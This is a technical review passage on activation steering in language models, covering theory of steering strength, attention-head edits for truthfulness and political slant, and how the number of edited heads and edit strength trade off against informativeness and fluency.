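Wolf and colleagues group answers into desired and undesired, or correct and incorrect, while *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* follows each token separately. Its main theorems apply to a much simplified model that represents each context as a single vector and uses a matrix to turn that vector into logits. Each token belongs to one concept, each context contains tokens from only one concept, and a token is more likely after contexts of its own concept. The theorems also assume that the model has learned its training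 data perfectly. Real text mixes concepts, but the simplification makes exact formulas possible.

In this model, a difference-of-means edit of strength α adds αM to each token's logit. M is the token's average log-probability after contexts that express the target concept, minus its average after the contrasting ones. It plays the part of m(w) in the arithmetic above. At any strength, the slope of a token's probability is:

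slope = current probability × (M − current average of M)

As α grows, probability shifts to tokens with high M, so the average of M rises. A token's probability rises while its own M is above the average, peaks when the average reaches it, and then falls.

In an invented example, an edit pushes a model towards joy in a context with three possible next words. "Ecstatic" has an M of 2, "happy" has 1, and "fine" has −1.

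| α | "ecstatic" | "happy" | "fine" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

The probability of "happy", a target word, peaks at α ≈ 1.2 and then falls as "ecstatic" becomes more likely. Raising α further makes the text more joyful only by making it repeat one word. As α increases, the probability keeps rising for tokens with the highest M, keeps falling for those with the lowest M, and has a single peak for all others. Target tokens have positive M and other tokens don't, so every off-target token peaks at a lower α than every target token. There is therefore a range of strengths in which unrelated words are becoming less likely and the target concept's vocabulary is still varied.

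The peak also depends on the context. If "ecstatic" had started at 0.30 and "fine" at 0.55, "happy" would have peaked at α ≈ 0.4 instead of 1.2. No single α is best for every prompt, which is a reason to adapt the strength to the input.

### Concepts, cross-entropy and very large α

Adding up the tokens of a concept smooths out the individual peaks. The target concept's total probability rises at every strength, along a tanh-shaped curve whose horizontal axis may be stretched unevenly. A concept whose tokens all have lower M than the rest of the vocabulary steadily declines. Concepts that contain neither the highest nor the lowest M can rise at first, but they lose all their probability in the limit. (The paper's prose describes them as returning to their original level, which doesn't match the limit in its own theorem.)

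For cross-entropy, the result near α = 0 has the same form as the one for KL divergence:

increase in cross-entropy ≈ (α²/2) × average variance of M

The average is over contexts. The loss has no linear term in α because the simplified model already fits its data perfectly, so an edit in any direction can only raise the loss. A real model fits less well, so its loss could have a small slope at α = 0, and a very weak edit in one direction would then lower the loss slightly.

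The quadratic rise can't continue indefinitely. A transformer normalises the residual vector before computing the logits, which discards the vector's length. As α grows, the added vector becomes much larger than everything else in the stream, and the logits approach those it would produce by itself. The output then no longer depends on the prompt, and the cross-entropy levels off. A parabola fitted at small α would therefore overestimate the cross-entropy at very large α, though the model is already useless at that point. The result that cross-entropy levels off covers the full transformer architecture, unlike the theorems on tokens and concepts.

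### Checks on eleven models

The researchers tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B, using twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying and medicine. They edited one layer at a time.

Most of the plotted tokens rose in probability, peaked and then fell, while a few kept rising. The plots cover only the eight most likely tokens at α = 200, so they are good evidence for the peaks but poor evidence on whether off-target tokens peak earlier.

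In all the models, cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text rose as α moved away from zero in either direction, then levelled off at large α. In a test of one concept, evil, MMLU accuracy also fell as the strength increased.

The results for concept probability were more mixed. At each strength, the researchers sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts and used a judge model to classify whether the concept was present. Most curves were S-shaped, but they were erratic for edits to early layers and for some concepts, such as lying. Llama 2 was less consistent than the other models. At some strengths, the most likely token was a punctuation mark, and the text degenerated.

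Some of the irregularity came from the judge. One curve for "evil" rose early, dipped and rose again because the judge had counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. A stricter prompt removed most of the early spike. Under the original prompt, the judge also accepted any word linked to the concept, even in a meaningless sentence, so gibberish could get a high concept probability in these experiments.

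### Another explanation of the damage

In the theories above, damage comes from pushing the logits of unrelated answers. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, instead suppose that a layer's normal activations occupy a limited region and that later layers process vectors reliably only near it. A strong edit would then move the activation out of that region, harming both the desired behaviour and general competence.

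They steered single layers of Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and compared the probabilities of two prepared answers, one expressing the target concept and one expressing its opposite. The ratio of the two probabilities measured preference for the concept, and their sum measured whether the model still produced valid answers. As steering strength increased, the logarithm of the preference odds rose linearly at first, then flattened. The validity measure was highest near zero steering strength, stayed close to its maximum over a narrow range, and declined on both sides before levelling off.

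This confirms, with a measure that doesn't rely on a judge, that gains come before damage. It is weaker evidence for the proposed cause. The curves that Xu and colleagues derived from their hypothesis fitted the data closely, with R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.95 in most settings. But the preference curve has nine adjustable constants, and many other smooth curves with one bend on each side would fit equally well.

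The two explanations make different predictions about strong edits. The first theorem of Wolf and colleagues implies that the desired behaviour approaches certainty as edit strength grows, and only other abilities suffer. If activations instead leave the region that later layers can handle, the desired behaviour should stall or collapse too. The flattening that Xu and colleagues measured and the degenerate text in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* both support the second explanation for strong edits. The two explanations are hard to tell apart when edit strength is near zero.

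### What the theories leave out for head edits

If K is fixed, a head edit fits the framework reasonably well. All the offsets scale with α, so a small edit should move the final hidden vector roughly in proportion to α. The linear gain and quadratic cost follow from this. The framework's numbers don't apply to head edits, because r and the α of Inference-Time Intervention have different units.

Neither theory includes K as a variable. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* analyses one vector in one layer, and Wolf and colleagues reduce all their edits to a single shift in the final hidden vector. Adding heads changes both the direction and length of that shift, which changes the margin, the random pushes and the position of the peak. Neither theory gives a rule for these changes.

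Such a rule would have to account for how useful the extra heads are and whether their unwanted pushes point the same way, as a rough extension shows. Suppose every head adds the same useful push to the target logits, plus an independent random push to everything else. With K heads edited at strength α, the useful part grows as αK and the variance of the random part grows as α²K. Doubling the number of heads and halving α would then keep the gain and halve the damage. This favours many weak edits over a few strong ones, but only while the extra heads are as useful as the first. Heads with less accurate probes may add little besides the random push. If the unwanted pushes of different heads point the same way, their variance grows as α²K², and spreading the edit over more heads has no advantage.

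The assumption of random effects is also less plausible for truthfulness edits. Wolf and colleagues tested it with racism and harmfulness vectors on exam questions, where there is little reason to expect the vectors to systematically favour or disfavour the correct answer. A direction computed from true and false statements might well favour correct answers on other factual questions, or favour noncommittal ones. Either would add a term proportional to α to the side effects, so harm could begin at even the smallest edit strength.

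## Raising the strength: truthfulness against informativeness

Editing attention heads also produces the rise and fall that theory predicts. On TruthfulQA, a stronger edit makes a model assert fewer falsehoods but also answer fewer questions. The informativeness lost per point of truthfulness gained varies widely between models, even with the same method.

### The sweep of K and α on LLaMA-7B

A strength sweep tests a model at a series of edit strengths to produce dose-response curves. Li and colleagues varied both the number of heads edited (K) and the strength (α) on LLaMA-7B, using a tenth of the TruthfulQA questions, and averaged the scores over five random seeds. True\*Info rose and then fell as the strength increased.

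*Inference-Time Intervention* uses K = 48 heads and a strength of α = 15, chosen after "considering multiple scores", including cross-entropy and KL divergence on web text. It gives no rule for weighing these scores, so another researcher could choose differently from the same curves. It recommends raising α if false answers are especially harmful and lowering it if helpfulness matters too.

They also varied α while counting how many questions the model answered with "I have no comment". The count rose along with truthfulness. The prompt may be part of the reason, because it invites this reply and uses it in one of its six examples, as the answer to a question asking for the square root of banana.

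The offsets may contribute too. Yin and colleagues point out that "I have no comment" is a reference answer to many TruthfulQA questions. The true pairs can therefore include this reply, while the false pairs contain only false claims, so the difference between their averages may point partly towards declining to answer. Rerunning the experiment without these replies in the training pairs would test this explanation.

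Many of the new true answers do have content, though. In the superstition category, the edit turned 8 of 22 answers from false to true and none from true to false. The unedited model predicted bad luck for anyone who walks under a ladder, and the edited model replied that nothing happens. Other changes are less useful. When asked about a smashed mirror, the edited model said that the pieces will break instead of predicting seven years of bad luck. When asked which dessert all humans agree is the healthiest and most delicious, it answered "I have no comment" instead of "chocolate". Scores rose in most categories, and the overall gain did not come from any single one.

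### How True\*Info can rise without better answers

Suppose an edit replaces some false but informative answers with "I have no comment" and changes nothing else. For each percentage point of answers replaced, True rises by one point and Info falls by one. If True\*Info is the product of the two shares, it rises as long as Info is higher than True, and it peaks when they are equal.

Unedited LLaMA-7B scored 31.6% on True and about 96.5% on Info, for a product of 30.5%. If a tenth of all its answers changed from false but informative to evasive, which counts as true but uninformative, the scores would become 41.6% and 86.5%, and the product would rise to 36.0%. With more such replacements, the product would peak at 41.0%, with both scores at about 64%, and then fall. An edit that only made the model more evasive would therefore also produce an inverted U in True\*Info.

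A second number helps to separate the two cases:

minimum share both true and informative = True + Info − 100%

The share of answers that are both true and informative is at least True + Info − 100%, because even if every uninformative answer is true, the remaining true answers must be informative. Replacing false but informative answers with true but uninformative ones raises True and lowers Info by the same amount, so this minimum doesn't change. The minimum equals the actual share when all uninformative answers are true, which is a reasonable approximation if most of them are "I have no comment".

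The trade-off between truthfulness and informativeness under True\*Info also depends on the model. For small changes, a one-point gain in True offsets a loss of Info/True points of Info. That is about three points for unedited LLaMA-7B and slightly less than one for a model with 89% on True and 84% on Info. Choosing α by True\*Info therefore tolerates much more evasion in a model that is usually wrong.

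### The same method in three models

Li and colleagues also edited Alpaca and Vicuna, two models made by training LLaMA-7B further to follow instructions. They report True and True\*Info. Dividing True\*Info by True gives Info, assuming they multiplied the overall shares of truthful and informative answers. If they multiplied the scores for each answer before averaging, the result is the share of truthful answers that were informative, which still measures evasiveness.

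In the next table, each arrow runs from the unedited model to the edited one. All figures except cross-entropy and KL divergence are percentages.

| Model | True | Info (by division) | True\*Info | Minimum both | Cross-entropy | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6 → 49.1 | 96.5 → 88.6 | 30.5 → 43.5 | 28.1 → 37.7 | 2.16 → 2.48 | 0.40 |
| Alpaca | 32.7 → 66.6 | 99.4 → 97.7 | 32.5 → 65.1 | 32.1 → 64.3 | 2.56 → 2.92 | 0.61 |
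| Vicuna | 55.6 → 88.6 | 92.6 → 83.5 | 51.5 → 74.0 | 48.2 → 72.1 | 2.63 → 3.36 | 1.41 |

The LLaMA-7B edit used far fewer questions to find its heads and directions than the other two, so Alpaca and Vicuna are the closest comparison. Both gained about 33 points on True. Alpaca lost less than 2 points of Info, while Vicuna lost 9, and Vicuna's KL divergence was more than twice as high. Perplexity (e raised to the cross-entropy) is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. It rose by 43% in Alpaca and doubled in Vicuna.

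Li and colleagues give only one chosen pair of settings, so they presumably edited 48 heads at α = 15 in both models. The two models have the same number of layers and heads, and α has the same unit in both. But that unit doesn't account for how strongly the rest of the model responds to the offset, so the same α can have a different effect in each model.

If KL divergence grew with the square of α, Vicuna would need an α of about 10 to match Alpaca's KL of 0.61. Vicuna's divergence of 1.41 at an α of 15 is far too large for that approximation to be reliable, so 10 would be only a first guess for a new sweep. The table also doesn't show that 15 was too strong for Vicuna. Even if all its uninformative answers were true, the share of answers that were both true and informative still rose by 24 points. A user who wants to avoid false claims might prefer an α of 15, while one who needs fluent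 general text might not.

In LLaMA-7B, the True score rose by 17.5 points, but multiple-choice accuracy rose only from 25.7% to 25.9%, which makes the gain look weaker. The edit changed what the model wrote much more than how it ranked the reference answers.

On LLaMA-7B, few-shot prompting, which adds example questions and answers to the prompt, reached 49.5% on both True and True\*Info, so it beat the edit alone without any measurable evasion. Adding the edit to this prompt raised True to 53.5% but lowered Info by about 4 points. The lowest possible share of answers that were both true and informative stayed at about 49.5%, so evasive replies could account for the entire gain.

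The other baseline, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model's weights on the true and false answers. It raised True to 47.1% with a KL divergence of only 0.01, but Info fell to about 77%, lower than with the head edit. Li and colleagues alternated this training with training on web text and also measured KL divergence on web text. A low KL on ordinary prose therefore doesn't rule out a large increase in evasive answers to questions.

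All these scores come from trained judge models. Li and colleagues checked some of the LLaMA-7B answers by hand, without knowing which version had produced them. The judges slightly overestimated truthfulness and underestimated informativeness, but they didn't seem biased towards either version.

### Comparing directions at their best strength

Li and colleagues compared four kinds of direction on LLaMA-7B and searched for the best α for each. They tested the difference of means, the probe weights, random directions, and contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that finds a direction from pairs of opposing answers without using labels for which answer is true. For CCS, they used labels only to decide which end of the direction was truthful.

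| Direction | Best α | True | Info (by division) | Cross-entropy | KL | Gain in True ÷ √KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 31.6 | 96.5 | 2.16 | 0 | – |
| Random | 20 | 32.3 | 96.6 | 2.19 | 0.02 | 5 |
| CCS | 5 | 34.7 | 96.3 | 2.21 | 0.06 | 13 |
| Probe weights | 15 | 36.3 | 95.9 | 2.21 | 0.06 | 19 |
| Difference of means | 20 | 45.1 | 93.8 | 2.41 | 0.27 | 26 |

The last column gives a rough comparison of directions with different values of α. For a small edit, the gain is linear in α and the KL divergence is quadratic, so dividing the gain by the square root of the KL should remove the effect of α. The difference of means still does best on this measure, so its lead doesn't come only from the stronger edit. However, these edits are not small, and the gain and the KL were measured on different texts.

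The random directions are the most useful control. At the same α of 20, the difference-of-means edit produced a KL divergence more than 13 times as large as the random edit did, which under the quadratic approximation means it spread the logits about 3.7 times as widely. The random edit also left Info unchanged. This suggests that the evasive answers come from something specific to the truth direction rather than from moving 48 heads far from their normal outputs.

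The control has a weakness, because α counts standard deviations along whichever direction the researcher chose. If a head's outputs vary less along a random direction than along the truth direction, the random offset is also shorter. A stricter control would match the lengths of the total edits in the residual stream. Matching lengths per head would not be enough, because random pushes from different heads would partly cancel, while pushes towards truth might add up. Li and colleagues similarly suggest that disturbing a single head hardly affects fluency or knowledge, but coordinated pushes to many heads can change a high-level tendency such as truthfulness.

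Li and colleagues also conclude from the comparison that the direction most correlated with truth may not be the one that causes truthful text. A probe trained to classify answers gives little weight to dimensions in which both groups of answers vary a lot, even if the group averages differ there, so its direction can point well away from the line joining the two averages.

The size of the difference is less certain than its existence. Over five runs, True\*Info had a standard deviation of about 5 points for the difference-of-means edit, compared with about 1 point for the probe weights. With that much variation, a sweep run only once could easily peak at the wrong α. The best α for the difference of means was 20 in this comparison but 15 in the original sweep, which used fewer questions and took several scores into account.

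### Reruns on Llama 2

Other researchers have since used the method as a baseline on newer models. They report Info directly and calculate True\*Info by multiplying the True and Info shares.

| Source and model | True | Info | True\*Info | Minimum both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues, Llama 2-7B | 35.7 → 52.3 | 92.7 → 81.4 | 33.1 → 42.6 | 28.4 → 33.7 |
| Yin and colleagues, Llama 2-13B | 38.6 → 46.9 | 93.9 → 78.5 | 36.3 → 36.8 | 32.5 → 25.4 |
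| Cheng and colleagues, Llama 2-7B-chat | 66.8 → 94.5 | 99.5 → 80.6 | 66.5 → 76.1 | 66.3 → 75.0 |

In all three models, Info fell by more than 11 points. The 13B result is the most worrying because True rose by 8 points and Info fell by 15, yet True\*Info still rose slightly. If the uninformative answers were all true, the edit reduced the share of answers that were both true and informative by 7 points. Yin and colleagues had tuned α on validation data and reported that an α of 15 worked robustly in all their settings. A setting that seems robust can therefore still make one model's written answers less useful.

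Yin and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge because the original judge models were no longer available. They told it to count "I have no comment" as informative when a question has no knowable answer, such as who won the 2032 presidential election. Such refusals shouldn't have lowered Info, so the drop probably reflects unhelpful answers to questions that have knowable answers. Because the judges differ, the scores aren't directly comparable with those from 2023.

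How much informativeness is lost depends on how the heads are edited. With offsets learned by training, Yin and colleagues reached 67.2% on True and 87.5% on Info in the 7B model, and 67.5% and 90.7% in the 13B model. In both models, the answers were more truthful and less evasive than with Inference-Time Intervention, though Info was still lower than without editing.

The chat model began with far more truthful answers than the other two. Cheng and colleagues say their version of the baseline shifts heads along the probe directions. The 2023 method normally uses the difference of means, so their version may not match it exactly. Their baseline's scores are identical to those they list for a variant of their own method that applies one fixed strength to every answer.

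In their comparison, SADI, which edits heads by rescaling their outputs according to the input, scored 76.6% on True\*Info, almost the same as the 76.1% for Inference-Time Intervention. But the similar products hide different behavior. SADI scored 77.7% on True and 98.5% on Info, so the edited model nearly always gave an informative answer but was wrong on more than a fifth of the questions. Inference-Time Intervention scored 94.5% on True and 80.6% on Info, so its model was rarely wrong but was uninformative on almost a fifth.

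A whole-layer edit in the same comparison had a worse trade-off. Contrastive activation addition, which adds a difference-of-means vector to the residual stream, raised True only to 71.6% while Info fell to 83.8%. Their product fell to 60.0%, below the unedited model's. This result covers one layer-based method in one model, so it doesn't show that head edits are generally safer.

Cheng and colleagues also varied the number of heads and the strength for their own method. As either setting increased, MC1, MC2 and True kept rising while Info kept falling. True\*Info was highest at 18 heads and α = 60, where they describe True and Info as relatively balanced. The product of the two scores tends to peak near such a balance when evasive answers replace false ones. The best setting for MC2 was different, and a researcher who tuned on MC2 alone would not have seen that Info was falling.

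### A strength sweep on political slant

Truthfulness is an unusual target because a model can improve its score by declining to answer. A noncommittal essay, by contrast, should score near the middle of a scale from liberal to conservative. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) ran a sweep of this kind on Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b-instruct and Vicuna-7b.

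They prompted each model to write statements in the names of 552 US lawmakers. For each head, they trained a probe to predict the lawmaker's DW-NOMINATE score, a standard measure of how liberal or conservative a voting record is. The best probes' predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the real scores. The offset for a head was the probe's weights multiplied by the standard deviation of the head's outputs and by α. A negative α pushed the text in a liberal direction and a positive α in a conservative one. They did not scale the weights to length one, so their α is in a different unit from the 2023 sweep's.

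The sweep covered seven values of α from −30 to 30, six values of K from 16 to 96, and nine issues, including abortion, gun control and free speech. Each model wrote one essay for each combination, making 1,134 essays across all models. GPT-4o rated their slant on a seven-point scale. Ten people with a balanced mix of party affiliations rated a sample of 21 essays, and their average ratings agreed closely with GPT-4o's (intraclass correlation 0.91).

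In all three models, essays became more conservative on average as α increased. For edits to 64 or more heads, the correlation between α and slant was 0.607 in Llama-2-7b-chat, 0.396 in Mistral-7b-instruct and 0.381 in Vicuna-7b. These correlations measure how consistently slant changes with α, not how much it changes. In Mistral and Vicuna, α would poorly predict the slant of any single essay. Slant followed α most reliably on immigration and abortion, and less reliably on issues such as free speech and trust in science.

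Kim and colleagues chose the range after testing α from −50 to 50. When α was above 30 or below −30, fewer than 40% of each model's essays were coherent. They set this limit before measuring slant in the main sweep, which is better than finding out afterwards that many of the scores came from incoherent text. However, the slant rater was prompted only for a number from 1 to 7, so any incoherent essay left in the sweep would still have received a score.

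Editing the essays in the liberal direction also made them much longer on some issues, especially gun control and climate change. In a separate test on a 2023 strike by US car workers, unedited Llama-2-7b-chat wrote a paragraph about the dates, companies and demands. At α = 20, it wrote a single sentence calling the strike unnecessary and the unions' demands excessive. The slant score measures the change of opinion but not the missing facts. A sweep on political slant therefore needs its own equivalent of Info, such as the number of relevant facts in each essay.

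Multiple-choice questionnaires avoid the problem of rating essays, but non-answers can still distort the results. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) used difference-of-means offsets on attention heads to shift answers to the Political Compass Test in five languages, including English and French. The test consists of 62 statements that the model must agree or disagree with. Even without an edit, Llama-3.1-8B gave no usable answer about 0.5% of the time in English and 15.5% in French. Researchers sweeping α would have to report this rate at every value and in each language.

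## Choosing how many heads to edit

Researchers have reported good results from editing between 1% and 20% of a model's heads, and sometimes from editing all of them. Raising K spreads the edit over more of the model, so each head needs a smaller offset. If researchers train the offsets, a higher K also gives them more parameters to train. But they add heads in order of rank, so each new head tends to be less closely related to the behaviour than those before it. How soon the extra heads start to do harm depends largely on how researchers set each offset's length.

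### All heads, selected coordinates or whole heads

*Inference-Time Intervention* compared three ways of choosing what to edit in LLaMA-7B. One edited all 1,024 heads, and another edited only the top K. For the third, Li and colleagues joined the outputs of all heads into one vector, trained a single probe on it, and edited the coordinates with the largest probe weights. They edited as many coordinates as K heads contain, which for 48 heads is 6,144 out of 131,072. Each option had its own best α.

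| Edit | Best α | True | Info (by division) | True\*Info | Cross-entropy | KL | Gain in True ÷ √KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 31.6 | 96.5 | 30.5 | 2.16 | 0 | – |
| All heads | 5 | 37.1 | 95.4 | 35.4 | 2.19 | 0.08 | 19 |
| Selected coordinates | 15 | 55.3 | 70.9 | 39.2 | 4.01 | 1.95 | 17 |
| Selected whole heads | 20 | 45.1 | 93.8 | 42.3 | 2.41 | 0.27 | 26 |

Editing selected coordinates gave the highest True score but did by far the most damage. Perplexity rose from about 9 to 55, and more than a quarter of the answers were uninformative. If all the uninformative answers were true, the share of answers that were both true and informative fell from 28% to 26%.

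One possible reason is that a head's coordinates are somewhat arbitrary. If we rotated a head's output and undid the rotation in the head's block of the output matrix, the model would behave the same, but different coordinates would have the largest probe weights. Selecting whole heads avoids this problem.

Editing all heads had little effect, good or bad. Its best α was a quarter of the best α for selected heads, so it edited the most useful heads much more weakly. The combined probe was also only slightly more accurate than the best single-head probe (84.4% compared with 83.3%), which suggests that the heads carry largely the same information about truth.

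The comparison supports selecting heads, but it doesn't show that 48 is the right number, because it includes no K between 48 and 1,024. The 3-point lead of whole heads over coordinates is smaller than the variation between runs, so it could be due to chance. The sevenfold difference in KL divergence is much less likely to be.

### LoFiT: training the offsets

Yin and colleagues replaced the probes and averages with training. Their method, LoFiT, has two steps, both of which keep the model's own weights frozen.

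The first step selects the heads. It multiplies each coordinate of every head's output by its own factor, 1 + A, where A starts close to zero. Training adjusts the values of A on at most 500 examples of the task, with a penalty on their size that keeps most of them small. The K heads whose A values form the longest vectors go on to the second step.

The second step discards the factors and uses the same examples to train an offset v for each selected head. These offsets are the only edits in the finished model.

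Ranking heads by the length of their trained offsets worked less well than ranking them by trained scaling, though it seems more direct. Yin and colleagues suspect that scaling is less prone to overfitting because it can only amplify or suppress what a head already produces.

They ran most experiments with either about 3% or about 10% of the heads.

| Model | K at about 3% | Numbers trained | K at about 10% | Numbers trained |
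|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 16 | 4,096 | 48 | 12,288 |
| Llama 2-7B | 32 | 4,096 | 96 | 12,288 |
| Llama 2-13B | 48 | 6,144 | 160 | 20,480 |

The researchers varied K, the number of heads edited, on two reasoning tasks. CLUTRR asks how two characters in a short story are related, and MQuAKE asks questions whose answers follow from an altered fact. Accuracy rose with K up to about 10% of the heads and levelled off between 10% and 20%. The researchers suggest that an edit to less than 10% of the heads, which has fewer than about 10,000 trainable numbers, may have too few to express what the task needs. They recommend 3% for the smallest possible edit and 10% for the best balance between size and accuracy.

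Their main results suggest that this threshold depends on the task. Each arrow below points from the score with 3% of the heads edited to the score with 10% edited.

| Model | TruthfulQA (MC1) | MQuAKE | CLUTRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 60.5 → 60.2 | 69.4 → 73.7 | 86.7 → 91.2 |
| Llama 2-7B | 58.1 → 56.3 | 73.4 → 73.7 | 89.7 → 92.0 |
| Llama 2-13B | 56.7 → 57.0 | 76.2 → 76.3 | 89.7 → 92.2 |

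Tripling the number of edited heads improved CLUTRR scores in all three models, but improved MQuAKE scores only in Gemma-7B. It didn't improve TruthfulQA scores in any model, so about 4,000 trained parameters were apparently enough for truthfulness. Each score is an average of only two runs, so differences of less than a point mean little.

The plateau may extend well beyond 20%. RED, one of the methods Yin and colleagues compared with LoFiT, trains a scaling factor and an offset for every coordinate of every head, so its K is effectively 100%. Its average scores on these tasks were 75.2, 74.5 and 74.5 in the three models, compared with 75.9, 74.1 and 75.6 for LoFiT with 10% of the heads. Editing the other 90% brought no consistent gain and did little harm to these scores.

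### Why trained offsets tolerate more heads

Inference-Time Intervention sets each head's offset separately, so adding a 49th head leaves the other 48 offsets unchanged and usually makes the total edit larger. A head gets a full-sized offset even if its probe is useless.

Training adjusts all the offsets together to reduce a single loss on the model's final output. If two heads push the output in the same direction, larger offsets no longer reduce the loss once their combined push is large enough. Updates to a head that doesn't affect the answer tend to point in different directions from batch to batch and mostly cancel, so its offset stays small. K then acts as an upper limit on the number of heads that matter, which would explain why accuracy levels off instead of falling.

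LoFiT has no α, but its learning rate partly determines how strong the edit can be. The optimiser, AdamW, changes each trained number by roughly the learning rate at most in one step. For CLUTRR, 300 training examples in batches of 8 over 5 epochs make about 190 steps. For Llama 2-7B, the learning rate was 0.01 with 32 heads and 0.005 with 96, so no trained number could move much more than 1.9 with 32 heads or 0.95 with 96. The vector of all the trained numbers could therefore have a length of at most about 122 with 32 heads and 105 with 96. Real offsets will be much shorter, but halving the learning rate lowered this limit by more than tripling the number of heads raised it.

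Most of the other settings follow the same pattern. Across three models and three tasks, the chosen learning rate was lower with 10% of the heads than with 3% in seven of the nine cases and the same in the other two. Yin and colleagues also found that training with fewer heads needed a higher learning rate to be stable. Sweeping K at a fixed learning rate would therefore be as misleading as sweeping it at a fixed α.

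Training also makes the choice of heads less important. Yin and colleagues trained offsets on randomly chosen heads, using the 3% setting. Averaged over the three models and three tasks, accuracy was 38.5% without an edit, 69.4% with random heads, 71.9% with heads ranked by probe accuracy and 73.4% with heads ranked by LoFiT's first step. Editing random heads achieved almost nine tenths of the gain from editing the heads LoFiT ranked highest.

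The choice of heads matters for truthfulness edits, though. On TruthfulQA, editing random heads in Llama 2-7B gave an MC1 of 46.6%, compared with 58.1% for the heads LoFiT selected. Heads that work for one behaviour are also a poor default for another. Using heads selected for a different task lowered MC1 by as much as 10 points, and in Llama 2-13B it could be worse than using random heads.

### A grid of K and α with fixed offsets

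Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, varied the number of heads and the strength of the edit together. They studied behaviours that show only over a whole response, making three chat models with 10 to 14 billion parameters refuse harmless requests, criticise a user's haiku more frankly, or answer in verse.

The researchers rank heads by their causal effect on the model's response, from largest to smallest. To rank heads for verse, they run the model on a question with an instruction to answer in prose. They then replace one head's output with its output under an instruction to answer in verse, and measure how much more likely the verse response becomes relative to the prose one.

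The grid covered twelve values of K (every whole percentage of the heads from 1% to 10%, plus 50% and 100%) and ten values of α from 1 to 10. In the main version, α multiplied the raw difference of means. A response counted as a success only if a judge model gave it full marks for the intended behaviour, relevance and fluency. As K and α increased, the success rate rose, levelled off and then dropped.

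The next table gives the best setting for difference-of-means offsets, with the success rate in brackets.

| Behaviour | OLMo-13B | Qwen-14B | SOLAR-10.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franker criticism | 6%, α = 8 (100%) | 2%, α = 6 (100%) | 1%, α = 9 (100%) |
| Refusal | 9%, α = 10 (96%) | 9%, α = 7 (94%) | 8%, α = 10 (64%) |
| Verse | 9%, α = 10 (94%) | 9%, α = 9 (96%) | 8%, α = 6 (96%) |

The search for these settings covered only values of K below 10%. Four of the nine results are at that limit and three are at the highest α, so the best settings for refusal and verse may be outside the range searched.

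The results for criticism are also weak evidence about which heads matter, because editing a random 3% of the heads could achieve a 100% success rate. These rates are optimistic, since the same 50 prompts per behaviour were used to rank the heads, calculate the offsets and score the edits. On a different set of prompts about sycophancy, the success rate fell to between 10% and 30%.

Averaged over the whole grid and all nine combinations of model and behaviour, difference-of-means offsets succeeded 51% of the time on heads ranked by this causal test, 37% on heads ranked by probe accuracy and 32% on random heads. Probe accuracy, which Inference-Time Intervention uses to rank heads, was therefore only slightly better than random selection. These averages include many poor settings, so they reflect how well each ranking works across settings rather than its best result.

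The ranking again mattered less when the edits were learned from examples. At least one version of the causal ranking significantly beat the probe or random baseline in 94% of comparisons with difference-of-means offsets, but in only 44% with learned edits.

Unlike the 2023 comparison, this one found that editing every head could work. In some combinations of model and behaviour, adding the difference of means to all heads at α = 1 worked as well as a stronger edit to selected heads. The different offset formulas may explain the disagreement. A raw difference of means is short for a head whose two averages barely differ, so adding it has little effect on unrelated heads, whereas *Inference-Time Intervention* scales every direction to length one. Consistent with this, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues found that scaling their difference-of-means vectors to a standard length made the results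 worse.

They still describe all-head edits as brittle, because fluency and relevance sometimes declined. MMLU accuracy generally fell as K and α increased, but editing all heads at α = 1 reduced it only slightly.

### Edits that flip heads or redirect attention

Two other sweeps of K changed heads without adding an offset to their outputs. Their α values don't apply to offset edits, but the sweeps show how quickly relevant heads can run out as K increases.

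In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) started with a list of words for a concept, such as colours. Each word has a row in the model's final output matrix, and the researchers ranked heads by how much of the variation in their outputs these rows could explain. They then flipped the sign of the top heads' outputs. In Mistral-7B, flipping 8 heads (0.8% of the total) noticeably reduced accuracy on questions whose answer was a country, while accuracy on other questions fell more slowly.

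The best number of heads to edit depended on the concept. The next table shows the results of attempts to remove colour words or quantity words from image captions written by LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a model that takes images and text as input. All figures are percentages of the unedited model's score, and caption quality measures agreement with captions written by people.

| Heads flipped | Colour words left | Caption quality | Quantity words left | Caption quality |
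|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 27 | 96 | 84 | 99 |
| 16 | 18 | 91 | 10 | 83 |
| 32 | 14 | 80 | 9 | 81 |

For colours, editing the first 8 heads produced most of the reduction in colour words, and going from 8 to 32 lowered quality more than it reduced colour words. For quantities, editing 8 heads had almost no effect, while editing 16 had nearly the full effect. A sweep that skipped from 8 to 32 would have missed the best number of heads for quantities.

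Even for the same behaviour, the effect of editing more heads can depend on the prompts. Basile and colleagues flipped 8, 16 and 32 heads associated with toxic language in Mistral-7B. On one set of prompts, toxic responses fell to 83%, 67% and 66% of their original number, so going from 16 to 32 heads made almost no difference. On another set, they fell to 83%, 68% and 49%, and were still falling at 32 heads.

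Editing too many heads could also harm the model, even when the heads were chosen at random. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has fewer heads, flipping 8 random heads kept image-classification accuracy at 93% or more of its original level on all six datasets. With 32 random heads, it fell to 53% on one dataset and 38% on another. For captioning with this model and Gemma3-12B, editing 8 heads usually worked better than editing 16 or 32.

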